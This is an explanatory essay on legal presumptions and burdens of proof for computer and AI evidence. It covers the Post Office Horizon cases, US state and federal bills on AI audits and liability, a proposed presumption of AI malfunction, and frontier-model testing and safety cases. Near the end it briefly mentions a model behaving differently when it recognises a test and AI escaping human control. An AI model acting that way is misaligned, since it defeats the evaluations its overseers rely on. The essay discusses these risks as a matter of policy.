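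Other countries offer some evidence of the burden that stricter rules place on courts. Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner for the subpostmasters, cited a letter from Levitt about three of them. France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. Arbuthnot pointed out that their criminal courts have not ground to a halt. Levitt replied that the comparisons needed more work, which is fair, since a short summary of a foreign rule says little about how strictly courts apply it.

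The presumption made the Post Office's secrecy more effective, although some respondents to the government's consultation defended it by blaming the secrecy for the injustice. Section 69 might have changed little, because the Post Office could have called a Fujitsu engineer to say that Horizon worked, as it did against Misra. But if the Post Office had needed to prove that Horizon was reliable, missing error records would have weakened its case instead of the defendant's.

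### Disclosure in stages

Several proposals try to avoid both the cost of proving that every computer system is reliable and the unfairness of presuming it. Marshall, Christie, Ladkin and colleagues set out one in *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2021), which began as a paper for the Ministry of Justice. The party relying on the computer would first disclose documents that any well-run system should already have, such as its record of known errors and audit results. If these revealed no relevant problem, the court could usually accept the evidence. If they revealed one or didn't exist, that party would have to prove that no fault had affected the evidence.

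In the Dalmellington case, the accused subpostmaster would receive the error log without having to know that it existed. The cost would be modest, because Fujitsu already kept the log. But the log would not have helped her before anyone identified the bug, because it had no entry for the bug yet. Until then, she would have needed her branch's full transaction data, in which several identical deliveries close together would have looked suspicious.

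The EU's product liability rules also give claimants access to a maker's records, but only once they have a plausible case. The staged proposal would provide the first documents automatically, which helps people who don't yet know what went wrong. The proposal still depends on honest disclosure, and a prosecutor that hides a log from the defence under existing duties might do the same under new ones, although a court expecting the log would be more likely to notice that it was missing.

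### Reform since 2025, and AI

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice published a call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, which asked whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, explicitly including AI and algorithms, and gave Horizon and automated fraud detection as examples. The reform would not cover evidence that a device merely captures, such as photographs and text messages.

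The line is not easy to draw. The ministry classed breathalyser readouts as "captured", though a breathalyser calculates its result. Many phones also now use AI to alter photographs as they take them.

The consultation closed in April 2025. Levitt told the Lords in March 2026 that respondents had not agreed on whether there was a problem. The month before, the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti had tried to use the Victims and Courts Bill to remove the presumption by restoring section 69, partly because of AI and deepfakes (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)). The legal reform charity JUSTICE supported her in its briefing *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). In March, Chakrabarti offered a narrower version that would have abolished the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge.

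Chakrabarti withdrew both amendments. In return, Levitt promised that the government would ask the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules for criminal courts, to require more disclosure where computer evidence could decide an issue in the case. Levitt argued that the committee could act faster than Parliament and adjust its rules as technology changed.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee met ten days later. Its *20 March 2026 minutes* (2026) show that it did not discuss computer evidence and that the chair expected other court reforms to occupy it for some months. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which the committee made on 29 June, left the parts on disclosure and expert evidence unchanged. The committee's powers may also be too narrow to abolish the presumption. Its *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026) record its view that its rules can't determine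 whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter of common law. The presumption is also common law, so new rules could probably only make it easier to rebut.

Even a well-designed disclosure rule would suit AI poorly if it covered only whether a computer was working properly. A language model that invents a sentence in a summary of a police interview may be running exactly as its developer built it, with no malfunction to find in an error log. A court needs to know how often the model makes this kind of mistake on this kind of material. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in law enforcement, proposed three tiers of scrutiny for computer evidence, one of them for complex probabilistic systems. Deepfakes raise a different problem. The court has to decide whether a recording is genuine, which has little to do with a computer's reliability, since a program that makes a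 convincing fake is also working properly.

### From accounting software to injury claims

Horizon's lessons apply only partly to people injured by AI systems. Most of the cases were prosecutions, in which the Post Office was often the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor at once. It also broke its duty to disclose evidence that helped the defence. A company defending an injury claim doesn't have all three roles, and the injured person suing it doesn't risk prison.

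Reliability is also different from safety. If the insulin app recommends four times the usual dose and its log accurately records this, the log is reliable but the app is dangerous. Presuming the log correct would then help the patient. But if the log showed a normal dose and she remembered a much higher one, the same presumption would help the maker, which controls the log.

English civil courts can apply the presumption too. In a Horizon case in 2007, the High Court held that Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster who represented himself, had to show that the accounts he had signed were wrong. He couldn't, and the judge ordered him to pay about £26,000 plus the Post Office's costs of £321,000. In March 2026, Arbuthnot asked Levitt whether the rules for civil courts would change as well. She said this fell outside the bill but agreed to discuss it with him.

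## US state bills that would presume AI developers careful

The English presumption about computers favours whoever relies on a computer's records. Since 2024, several American bills have proposed to favour the companies that build AI systems, either by presuming that they took reasonable care or by blocking claims against them. One of these, California's SB 813, offered near-complete immunity in March 2025 for AI systems that a private body had certified. By the time Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026, all that remained of this idea was one sentence about the effect of an audit in a lawsuit.

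### From immunity to a weak presumption

SB 813 started as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their clients' records, according to the digests collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Its author, the Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the whole text on 26 March 2025. Under the new version, the state's attorney general would designate private certifiers, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, and AI companies could choose to have their models and applications certified. If a system was certified when it injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be an affirmative defence to the claim. The only exception would be for intentional misconduct.

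Suppose the insulin app from the first section had such a certificate. Its maker would win by proving that it did. The engineers' internal message about the fault would probably not help the patient, because leaving a known fault in place is usually careless or reckless, and neither was enough to defeat this protection.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for the April hearing, pointed out that the defence protected everyone who used a certified system as well as its developer. If a company noticed serious safety problems in the certified software that drove its cars but sent the cars out anyway, and one killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The analysis added that companies would have a reason not to look for dangers, because nobody could prove intent if a company didn't know about them.

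McNerney agreed to amend SB 813, and the committee passed it 10–0. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the 1 May version contained a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system had exercised reasonable care. Companies that only used the system lost their protection. An injured person could overcome the presumption by introducing "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption".

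This amendment removed almost all of the bill's value to developers. The wording is close to Thayer's "bursting bubble". A patient suing for negligence has to produce evidence of carelessness anyway, and the same evidence would dispose of the presumption. The new version also presumed only care. A patient who claimed that the app was defective, under the strict liability that applies to products, wouldn't have had to deal with it at all. (The Appropriations analysis still called the bill a shield against liability. It also warned that the presumption might encourage people to sue, which is a strange thing to expect of a presumption that favours defendants.)

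The Appropriations Committee held the bill back in May 2025. McNerney revived it in January 2026 after deleting the presumption, giving the attorney general's role to a new state commission and renaming the certifiers independent verification organizations (IVOs). The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) gives no reason for the deletion. The Senate passed this version 31 to 7, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

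| Version | Effect of a certificate or audit in an injury claim | Whom it helps | What the claimant needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Affirmative defence | Any defendant | Proof of intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Presumption of reasonable care | The developer | Admissible contrary evidence |
| January 2026 | None stated | Nobody in particular | Proof of the claim |
| September 2026 (law) | Relevant evidence, not conclusive | Either side | Proof of the claim |

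### What the signed law does in court

The sentence about lawsuits came from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, whose *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists it among the amendments that McNerney accepted in July after discussions with interested groups. In the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), it applies to any action alleging that someone's development, modification or use of an AI system caused harm. It makes the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

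This sentence doesn't shift either burden of proof, and it broadly restates the usual American rule that compliance is only evidence. It could still affect what a judge lets the jury hear. If a California developer's audit faced the same objection that kept evidence of 510(k) clearance out of the pelvic mesh trial, the developer could now answer that the legislature has declared audits relevant.

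Read literally, the sentence makes it relevant that an audit took place, whatever the auditor concluded. A court would surely also want to know the result, and a patient could use a critical audit against the developer. The July wording also required an audit "on the system or model", but the final text omits those words. In late August the legislature made a related change to its definition of a covered audit, which used to concern whether an AI system meets minimum safety requirements and now concerns the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. Like the European standard EN 18286, such an audit provides little information about the product itself, so a judge should ask what the auditor examined before giving the audit much weight.

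The law doesn't require anyone to hire an IVO, and failing to follow a standard doesn't by itself make a company liable. The state must also publish a notice that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to work out who qualifies as an IVO, so it may be some years before a jury hears about an IVO's audit.

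### Should the law reward voluntary testing?

The main argument for the original bill was that the state has to offer developers something in return for outside testing, because the testing is voluntary. Testing costs money, and it can produce documents that an injured person later uses in court, so a cautious company lawyer might advise against it. A presumption of care would compensate the developer for the expense and the legal risk.

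Later events give this some support. TechNet, a technology trade association that had opposed the bill from the start, complained that the January 2026 version "lacks clear incentives". The Judiciary Committee's analysis had suggested that a certificate might be enough of a reward if customers and government buyers came to trust it. If few developers in California hire an IVO once the agency has designated some, supporters of a legal reward will have a better case than they had in 2025.

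The bill's supporters also argued that private experts can revise their tests faster than a legislature can amend a statute. A group of academics and civil society experts told the Judiciary Committee that it is very hard for traditional agencies to regulate a technology whose future abilities nobody can foresee. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, compared IVOs to the private bodies that write accounting standards and certify green buildings.

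This is a good argument for letting outside experts design the tests, and Europe's slow progress with AI standards strengthens it. But it isn't a reason for passing the tests to affect an injury claim. Somebody still has to decide whether the tests were good enough for the risk that injured the patient. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, argued that courts already do this. A developer can tell the court that it met a certifier's standards if they are sound, but a person whom inadequate standards failed to protect shouldn't lose a claim because of them.

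A developer could argue that it can't know in advance how much testing is enough, because juries are unpredictable and judge with hindsight. This uncertainty is a real problem, especially for a small company. The May 2025 presumption would hardly have reduced it, because any admissible contrary evidence would have ended the protection. The March version would have given developers certainty, but injured people would have had to pay for their own injuries.

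The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed the bill even though it offered their members immunity, which they evidently valued less than control over the standards. The Chamber objected that terms such as "heightened care" were undefined and that the bill excluded industry from the certifying bodies. TechNet preferred established standards organisations.

### Certifiers and their clients

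Certifiers depend on the companies they certify for income. The Judiciary Committee's analysis predicted a race to the bottom, in which certifiers compete for clients by lowering their standards. The March 2025 bill did little to prevent this. A certifier would have audited its own independence, and the attorney general could not have modified its plan. The only penalty for misconduct was the loss of its designation. Fathom, which expected to apply for a designation, thought only a handful of organisations would qualify. That would have limited the competition, but a developer unhappy with one certifier could still have tried another.

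The final law lets an IVO charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate but forbids any payment that depends on the result. The company still chooses its auditor, so a strict one may not be hired again. PIP, the maker of the fraudulent breast implants, also chose its own assessor. In 2026 policy proposals that the Assembly committee quotes, Anthropic suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators, which would address the problem more directly. Leniency also matters less when audits are only evidence, because a jury can be told who paid the auditor. Under the March 2025 bill, a lenient certificate would have ended the case.

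The other weakness is that a certificate goes out of date. SB 813 tied protection to the date of the injury, which is better than Michigan's drug law, under which protection depended on the drug's status when it left the maker's control. If a certifier withdrew a certificate, the developer would lose protection for later injuries. But each certifier would have decided how long its certificates lasted and which updates required a new one. If the insulin app's maker had installed a new model in March, and the change fell just below the certifier's threshold for requiring a new certificate, the January certificate would still have protected the maker in April.

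Withdrawing a certificate also comes too late for the people already harmed. A coalition of Californian advocacy groups objected that a developer would keep its immunity even while the certifier was taking steps to decertify it, and gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally shoots down a passenger plane. In a more ordinary case, if ten patients overdose before the certifier reacts, the developer would be protected in all ten cases because the app was still certified.

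### Ohio's strong presumption and Minnesota's weak one

Fathom has supported similar bills in other states, and two of them kept the presumption that California dropped: the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* (December 2025) and the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (March 2026). Large parts of the two bills are almost identical.

| | Ohio HB 628 | Minnesota SF 4636 |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses the IVOs | Attorney general | Commissioner of commerce |
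| What triggers the presumption | A licensed IVO had verified the system at the time of the injury, for the risk that caused it and within any market segment named in the licence | The same |
| What the court presumes | No liability | No liability |
| What rebuts it | Clear and convincing evidence of listed misconduct that caused the injury | Not specified |
| When the IVO must revoke verification | The developer or deployer fails the IVO's requirements, obstructs monitoring, breaks its own AI policies or ignores a corrective order | The same |

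The trigger is narrower and more sensible than the one in SB 813. An IVO receives a licence for particular risks, and a developer gets the presumption only if the IVO verified the system for the risk that caused the injury. If an IVO had checked the insulin app's protection against hackers but not its dosing, the presumption would not apply to the overdose.

When this presumption applies, it is broader than California's presumption of care. A court would presume that the defendant is not liable, which covers defect claims as well as negligence claims. Neither bill limits this presumption to developers, so a hospital that used the app carelessly could also benefit.

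In Ohio, the patient would then have to prove two things by clear and convincing evidence, a standard well above the ordinary one. If a judge thought her case 70 per cent likely to be right, she would normally win in an American civil court but would probably lose under this bill. Maisva (2026), in *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*, sets out both parts for Ohio's legislators. First, the defendant must have done one of the following:

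- engaged in intentional, wilful or reckless misconduct
- obtained the verification through material misrepresentations or omissions
- broken what it had told the IVO it would do
- failed to meet an express condition of the verification
- kept from the IVO newly identified risks or other information it had to disclose
- failed to carry out a correction that the IVO had ordered.

Second, that conduct must have been a proximate cause of the injury, meaning a cause close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible.

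The list does not include ordinary carelessness or product defects. Suppose the app's maker tested its new model badly and never noticed that it misread certain glucose patterns. The patient could prove all of this and still lose, unless the poor testing was reckless or broke a promise to the IVO. If the engineers did notice the fault and the maker hid it from the IVO, she has a ground for rebutting the presumption. But she must also show that the concealment contributed to her overdose, presumably because the IVO would have demanded a correction in time. The evidence for that is held by the maker and the IVO, which both have an interest in her being wrong.

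When a risk appears late, the Ohio bill treats hazards the developer knew about differently from those it missed. This gives developers a strong reason to report bad news and avoids the problem that Vicki Marsh, the Raptiva patient in Michigan, faced. An IVO is a private body with a state licence, so the reasoning that protected the FDA in *Buckman* shouldn't apply. But a developer that looks less carefully for hazards has less to report, and only the IVO's monitoring rules would stop it from benefiting.

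The list also fits badly with defendants other than developers. A hospital that bought a verified app may never have dealt with the IVO, in which case it could hardly have misled the IVO or ignored its orders. A patient suing the hospital would in practice have to prove recklessness or worse.

The liability section of Minnesota's bill sets out only the three triggers and leaves the courts to decide what rebuts the presumption. If ordinary proof is enough, the presumption gives a developer almost no benefit. Two bills with the same triggers could therefore produce opposite results in the same case if their standards for rebuttal differ.

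### When an IVO loses its licence

Both bills try to make IVOs careful by putting their licences at risk. The state must revoke an IVO's licence if new technology has made its methods obsolete, or if a system it verified causes material harm of the type the IVO was supposed to prevent. Either state's authority may first give the IVO a chance to correct the problem.

The severe penalty of revocation ought to discourage lenient certificates, but it also gives the IVO a reason to deny that a system it verified caused any injury. Revocation over one client's system could also affect the IVO's other clients. The presumption requires verification by an IVO that is "licensed" at the time of the injury, so on the most natural reading, every system the IVO had verified would lose protection for injuries after revocation, though neither bill says so outright. The person whose injury led to the revocation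 would still face the presumption, because the IVO was licensed when that injury occurred.

An IVO could also start using revised tests as soon as it notified the state. The authority would have six months to reject them, and the IVO would then have another 30 days to adapt its plan and assess whether the systems needed checking again. During those seven months or so, a developer could rely on a presumption based on tests that the state later found inadequate.

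Neither bill had made much progress by the spring of 2026. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* (2026) lists three committee hearings in March. Fathom and the Ohio Chamber of Commerce testified in favour, so business groups in Ohio and California disagreed on similar ideas. In Minnesota, track.mn's *SF4636* (2026) shows that the bill was sent to a Senate committee on 23 March, with no later action. Minutes of the Minnesota House of Representatives show that a House committee heard from Fathom on the companion bill and laid it over.

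### The federal FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would use independent verification organizations (IVOs) without rewarding developers for hiring them. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and it went to committee on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)).

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require every "very large frontier developer" to retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO). The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the company was controlling catastrophic risks adequately. The bill defines a very large frontier developer as one that has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious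 injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The bill's reporting duties carry penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately. The sections on reporting and IVO licensing do not presume that a developer with a favourable report took care. Such a report would also provide little evidence about most injuries, because the bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model could easily pass that test and still recommend the wrong dose to a patient.

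Because the assessments are compulsory, Congress doesn't need to offer developers legal protection in return for cooperating. Fathom welcomed the bill as a way to create a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, called it the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI, partly because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute. Both praised the flexibility that SB 813's supporters wanted, which this bill offers without relying on a presumption.

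The federal bill also treats honest certifiers better than Ohio's does. Under the federal bill, an IVO can lose its licence if a model it assessed turns out to be inadequately controlled, but not if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored. This defence gives IVOs a reason to write down what they find.

### Colorado: care presumed from compliance

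Other laws and bills have based protection on the developer's own compliance, without a certifier. Colorado's SB 24-205, enacted in 2024, required developers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, for example in hiring or lending. If a developer complied with the law's specific duties, such as giving customers documentation about the system's risks, there was a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. A similar presumption applied to companies that used the systems.

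Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, so the presumption would not have affected an injury claim like the insulin patient's. The presumption was also slightly circular, because a developer earned it by complying with a section of the law that itself required reasonable care. A court would probably have required compliance only with the section's more concrete duties, since otherwise a developer would have had to prove it took reasonable care before the court could presume that it had.

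One of those duties, which mattered for risks that appear late, required a developer that learned its system had caused discrimination to tell the attorney general and its customers within 90 days. A developer that kept quiet was no longer complying, so it lost the presumption. This is a neater way to end protection than waiting for a certifier to act, but it depends on the developer noticing the problem. Colorado never tested it because the legislature postponed the law and then repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect.

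### Illinois: publish and be protected

Illinois's SB 3444, a 2026 bill, went much further. It would have freed the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms" if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and transparency reports on its website. The bill covered models trained with more than $100 million of computing power. It defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, for instance after someone used the model to make a biological weapon.

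For a developer that had published its reports, this would have worked like a conclusive presumption of care against anyone who could prove only negligence. The basic fact in SB 3444 was also the weakest in these bills, because the developer wrote the documents itself. An IVO at least examines the system, and Colorado's developers had to carry out a set of duties.

The thresholds would allow negligence suits over smaller harms but block them over the largest, the reverse of what a law meant to encourage care would normally do. The insulin patient could sue as before, because her injury is far too small to count as a critical harm. Victims' families could sue for negligence if a model's failure killed 20 people, but not if it killed 200.

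OpenAI supported the bill, arguing that it concentrates on serious harm from the most advanced systems while still letting people and businesses use them, and that it would help avoid a patchwork of state rules. The second reason favours a single national rule, but it doesn't show that the rule should limit liability. A better argument for the bill is that a catastrophe could bankrupt any developer, and that the most likely culprit is a criminal who misused the model. Yet negligence law already lets a developer argue that somebody else's crime was the real cause. The prospect of bankruptcy also gives a company, its investors and its insurers a reason to insist on precautions, and the bill would have removed much of that incentive.

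Anthropic opposed SB 3444, arguing that transparency rules should make developers more accountable and not excuse them from liability. It supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have required frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and for protecting children, and which lacked SB 3444's liability shield.

In the end the legislature passed a third bill, SB 315, in May 2026, with public support from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 315 requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to hire an outside auditor every year. The committee mentions no protection from lawsuits in exchange. The governor signed the bill in July.

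## Proposals that put the burden of proof on AI developers

The state bills would have presumed that certain AI developers were careful, whereas two other proposals would put the burden of proof on developers. One would have courts presume that an opaque AI system malfunctioned when someone sues over its decision. The other would make developers submit their most powerful models to outside testing before release, and let the government block the ones that are too dangerous.

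### A presumption of malfunction

Hiller and Sewell (2025), in *Presumptions of AI Malfunction*, propose that courts presume certain AI systems to be flawed or biased and require the developer or vendor to explain the systems' decisions. The presumption would be rebuttable, and American judges could adopt it without legislation. It would apply to advanced systems that make consequential decisions about individuals and are opaque, meaning that outsiders can't tell how they reach their results.

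All three conditions concern the system and its task, not what the system did to the claimant. The EU's presumption for complex cases, by contrast, requires the claimant to show that a defect is likely. American law already has a narrower doctrine, the malfunction theory, which lets a claimant prove a defect by showing that a product failed in normal use and that nothing else is likely to explain the failure.

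That theory works badly for complicated machines. *A Broken Theory* (Beglinger, 2019) argues that surgical robots need a new doctrine and begins with the case of Roland Mracek, a prostate cancer patient. A robot displayed error messages during his operation, and his surgeon had to finish without it. Mracek blamed the robot for his later injuries, including erectile dysfunction. Federal courts rejected his claim because he had no expert to connect his injuries to the robot and hadn't ruled out other causes, such as the surgery itself.

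Defence-side critics think even this theory is too generous to plaintiffs. FDLI's *Black v. DJO Global, Inc* (2022) discusses a patient who relied on the theory, without an expert, after a medical device burned her skin. The label listed burns as a known risk, so the burn didn't show that the device had malfunctioned. The same objection applies to Hiller and Sewell's presumption, because an AI system that works properly also turns people down for jobs and loans.

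Hiller and Sewell build on Supreme Court decisions that used presumptions for reasons of probability, fairness and efficiency, and to decide cases where the truth is unknown. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), for example, investors sued a company over false statements. Such lawsuits would have been unworkable if each of thousands of shareholders had to prove that they had relied on a statement, so the Court let judges presume that investors rely on the market price, which reflects companies' public statements. The company can rebut this presumption, such as by showing that its statement never affected the price.

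Probability is the weakest of these reasons for AI, because nobody has shown that nearly all opaque AI systems are biased in the way that nearly all posted letters arrive. Access to evidence is a better reason. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes most AI systems as "black boxes" whose workings companies treat as trade secrets. Hiller and Sewell call this "self-designed opacity" and argue that it shouldn't shield a company from review.

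### An invented job interview

Suppose Grace, a nurse who grew up in Nigeria, applies for a job with a hospital chain in Ohio. An AI interviewer built on a language model talks to her for twenty minutes and scores her 41 out of 100. The chain rejects everyone below 50. Grace suspects that she lost points for her accent and sues for national-origin discrimination. She relies on disparate impact, a theory that covers practices that disproportionately exclude a group, even unintentionally. Hiller and Sewell apply their presumption to claims like hers.

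Without the presumption, Grace has to show that the interviewer rejects people like her unusually often, but she has one score and knows nothing about the other applicants. A judge may dismiss her claim before she can demand the vendor's data, and the data may not help her much if the vendor never compared results by accent.

With the presumption, the job applicant first proves the three conditions. A language model is advanced by any sensible definition, a job is consequential, and she was given no reasons for her score. The court then presumes that the system malfunctioned. In Hiller and Sewell's scheme, this leads to a second rebuttable presumption, that the system has a disparate impact.

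The vendor could contest a condition, perhaps by showing that the system records which answers lower an applicant's score. It could explain Grace's score by showing that she said her nursing licence had lapsed. It could also produce test results, which would help its case if 30 per cent of applicants with American accents pass and 29 per cent of those with West African accents do. If only 18 per cent of the second group pass, their rate is three fifths of the first group's. Federal guidelines from 1978 treated anything below four fifths as a rough sign of adverse impact, so those results would support Grace's case instead.

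A vendor that never ran such a test has little to offer and will probably lose on this issue. Under the ordinary rules, not testing can be an advantage, because it leaves nothing for a claimant to find. (Grace still might not win. An employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by proving that it is job-related and necessary.)

Grace's claim is federal, so Rule 301 would probably leave the burden of persuasion with her, and a plausible explanation from the vendor's engineer might be enough to end the presumption. This is a serious weakness, because a language model can generate a fluent explanation that has nothing to do with how it produced a score. A judge would learn more from an experiment in which actors gave the interviewer identical answers in different accents.

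If courts instead required the vendor to persuade them, the presumption would come close to fully reversing the burden of proof. Almost any language model used in hiring, lending or medicine would meet the three conditions. A vendor whose system was fair but impossible to explain could lose unless the court accepted test results in place of an explanation.

### Amodei's comparison with aircraft

The second proposal comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he compared frontier AI models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if their makers design them badly. He proposed rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the United States.

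Under this proposal, a qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas.

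This went well beyond federal policy at the time. President Trump's executive order of 2 June only encouraged companies to share models with government auditors a month before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Amodei's proposal may place less of the burden of proof on developers than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An aircraft maker has to show the FAA that its design complies with every applicable rule, and FAA guidance puts the acceptable chance of a catastrophic failure at around one in a billion per flight hour. Amodei gives no such figure. He writes that regulators should block models that don't meet "high standards of safety", which would put the burden on the developer. But under his specific measures, the government would block a model once somebody has determined that its risks are unacceptable. On that wording, the developer must submit to the tests, but the model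 can go on sale if the results are unclear.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation on 30 November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, summarises them:

1. Developers would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they started to train it or use it internally, as well as before release.
2. The government or licensed third parties would test models, with a power to block internal training as well as releases.
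3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, as supervisors do in banks.
4. Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
5. The law would set capability thresholds and block models that crossed one without matching gains in safety and security.

The fifth principle comes closest to putting the burden of persuasion on developers, because a model above the threshold stays blocked until it is safe enough.

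The waiting period ends on a fixed date whatever anyone has found, so it isn't really a rule of proof, although it gives testers time to look. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic has adopted 14 days as an experiment and has postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest.

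OpenAI's leaders have also said that companies should prove their safety measures before they build smarter systems, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

### Safety cases

In several industries, a company that has to prove its risks are acceptable writes a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. An operator can't run a platform until the regulator accepts its safety case.

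Suppose an AI developer has to show that its model, offered only through its own website, won't help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer argues that it filters out 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and bans anyone who keeps trying. Because the developer has set out each step, a reviewer can see how much depends on the bans. Without them, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one past the filter, if the attempts were independent.

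The stated use matters just as much. If the developer published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone could run it without the filter or the bans. The developer would then need a different argument, probably that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge.

Because the developer writes the safety case, it matters who judges it. The California committee describes a similar arrangement in the legislative framework that Anthropic published with the June essay. The developer writes a risk report. An evaluator with no financial interest in the company reads the unredacted version, has access to the company's most capable models and can question the company. The evaluator then publishes a review of the report's rigour, including any disagreement about the level of risk. Under Amodei's June proposal, the government would still decide whether to block a model.

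A safety case can become a paperwork exercise if no sceptical judge assesses it. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its recent safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who were supposed to prove the aircraft was safe had assumed it was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years.

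### Why developers might carry the burden

Developers hold most of the evidence, which is why several of the laws discussed earlier presume against makers. Developers also control the design, so one that expects to bear the burden of proof has a reason to build a model it can examine, keep records and test early. An injured person or a regulator can't do any of this after the model is finished.

The best argument for requiring proof before release is that a developer may be unable to pay for a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $50 billion is about to release a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. If it considers only money, it won't spend more than that on prevention, however strict the liability rules are. Money also can't compensate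 people who have died.

This argument applies only to very large harms. Grace's vendor can probably afford to pay her, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it a reason to be careful if she has a realistic chance of winning.

### Can anyone prove that a model is safe?

Testing can't prove that a danger is absent. If a model passes all of 10,000 independent tests, a statistician can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails fewer than about 3 times in 10,000. At a million uses a day, that would allow up to about 300 failures a day. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.

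Amodei accepts that nobody can reduce the risks to zero. No approval system requires that, including the FDA's for medical devices. The disagreement is over how much remaining risk to accept and who should decide when the evidence is unclear.

Some critics think Amodei accepts far too much risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving towards the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h in thick fog, and says the 14-day wait amounts to slowing down to 85. He wants development to halt. It would halt if developers had to convince a sceptical judge that their next model couldn't escape human control, and nobody yet knew how to show this. Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also believes that companies can build AI safely. His position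 therefore requires a standard of proof that a careful developer can meet.

### Delay, large firms and capture

David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump, has been the most prominent opponent of Amodei's approach. In August he called the idea of an AI regulator "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argues that models would wait in long queues for approval and that China wouldn't accept the same constraints (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

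Delay has drawbacks, as Amodei concedes about medicine. He notes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he wants faster approval for drugs discovered with AI. On AI development, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling even a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

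A waiting period for all American companies wouldn't change who is ahead among them, but it could reduce their lead over China. Amodei puts that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to Parekh. A 90-day wait would use up a quarter to a half of it for each new generation of models, if it delayed the next model by the full 90 days. The actual delay should be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the older model. Amodei also wants tighter export controls to stop China from catching up in the meantime.

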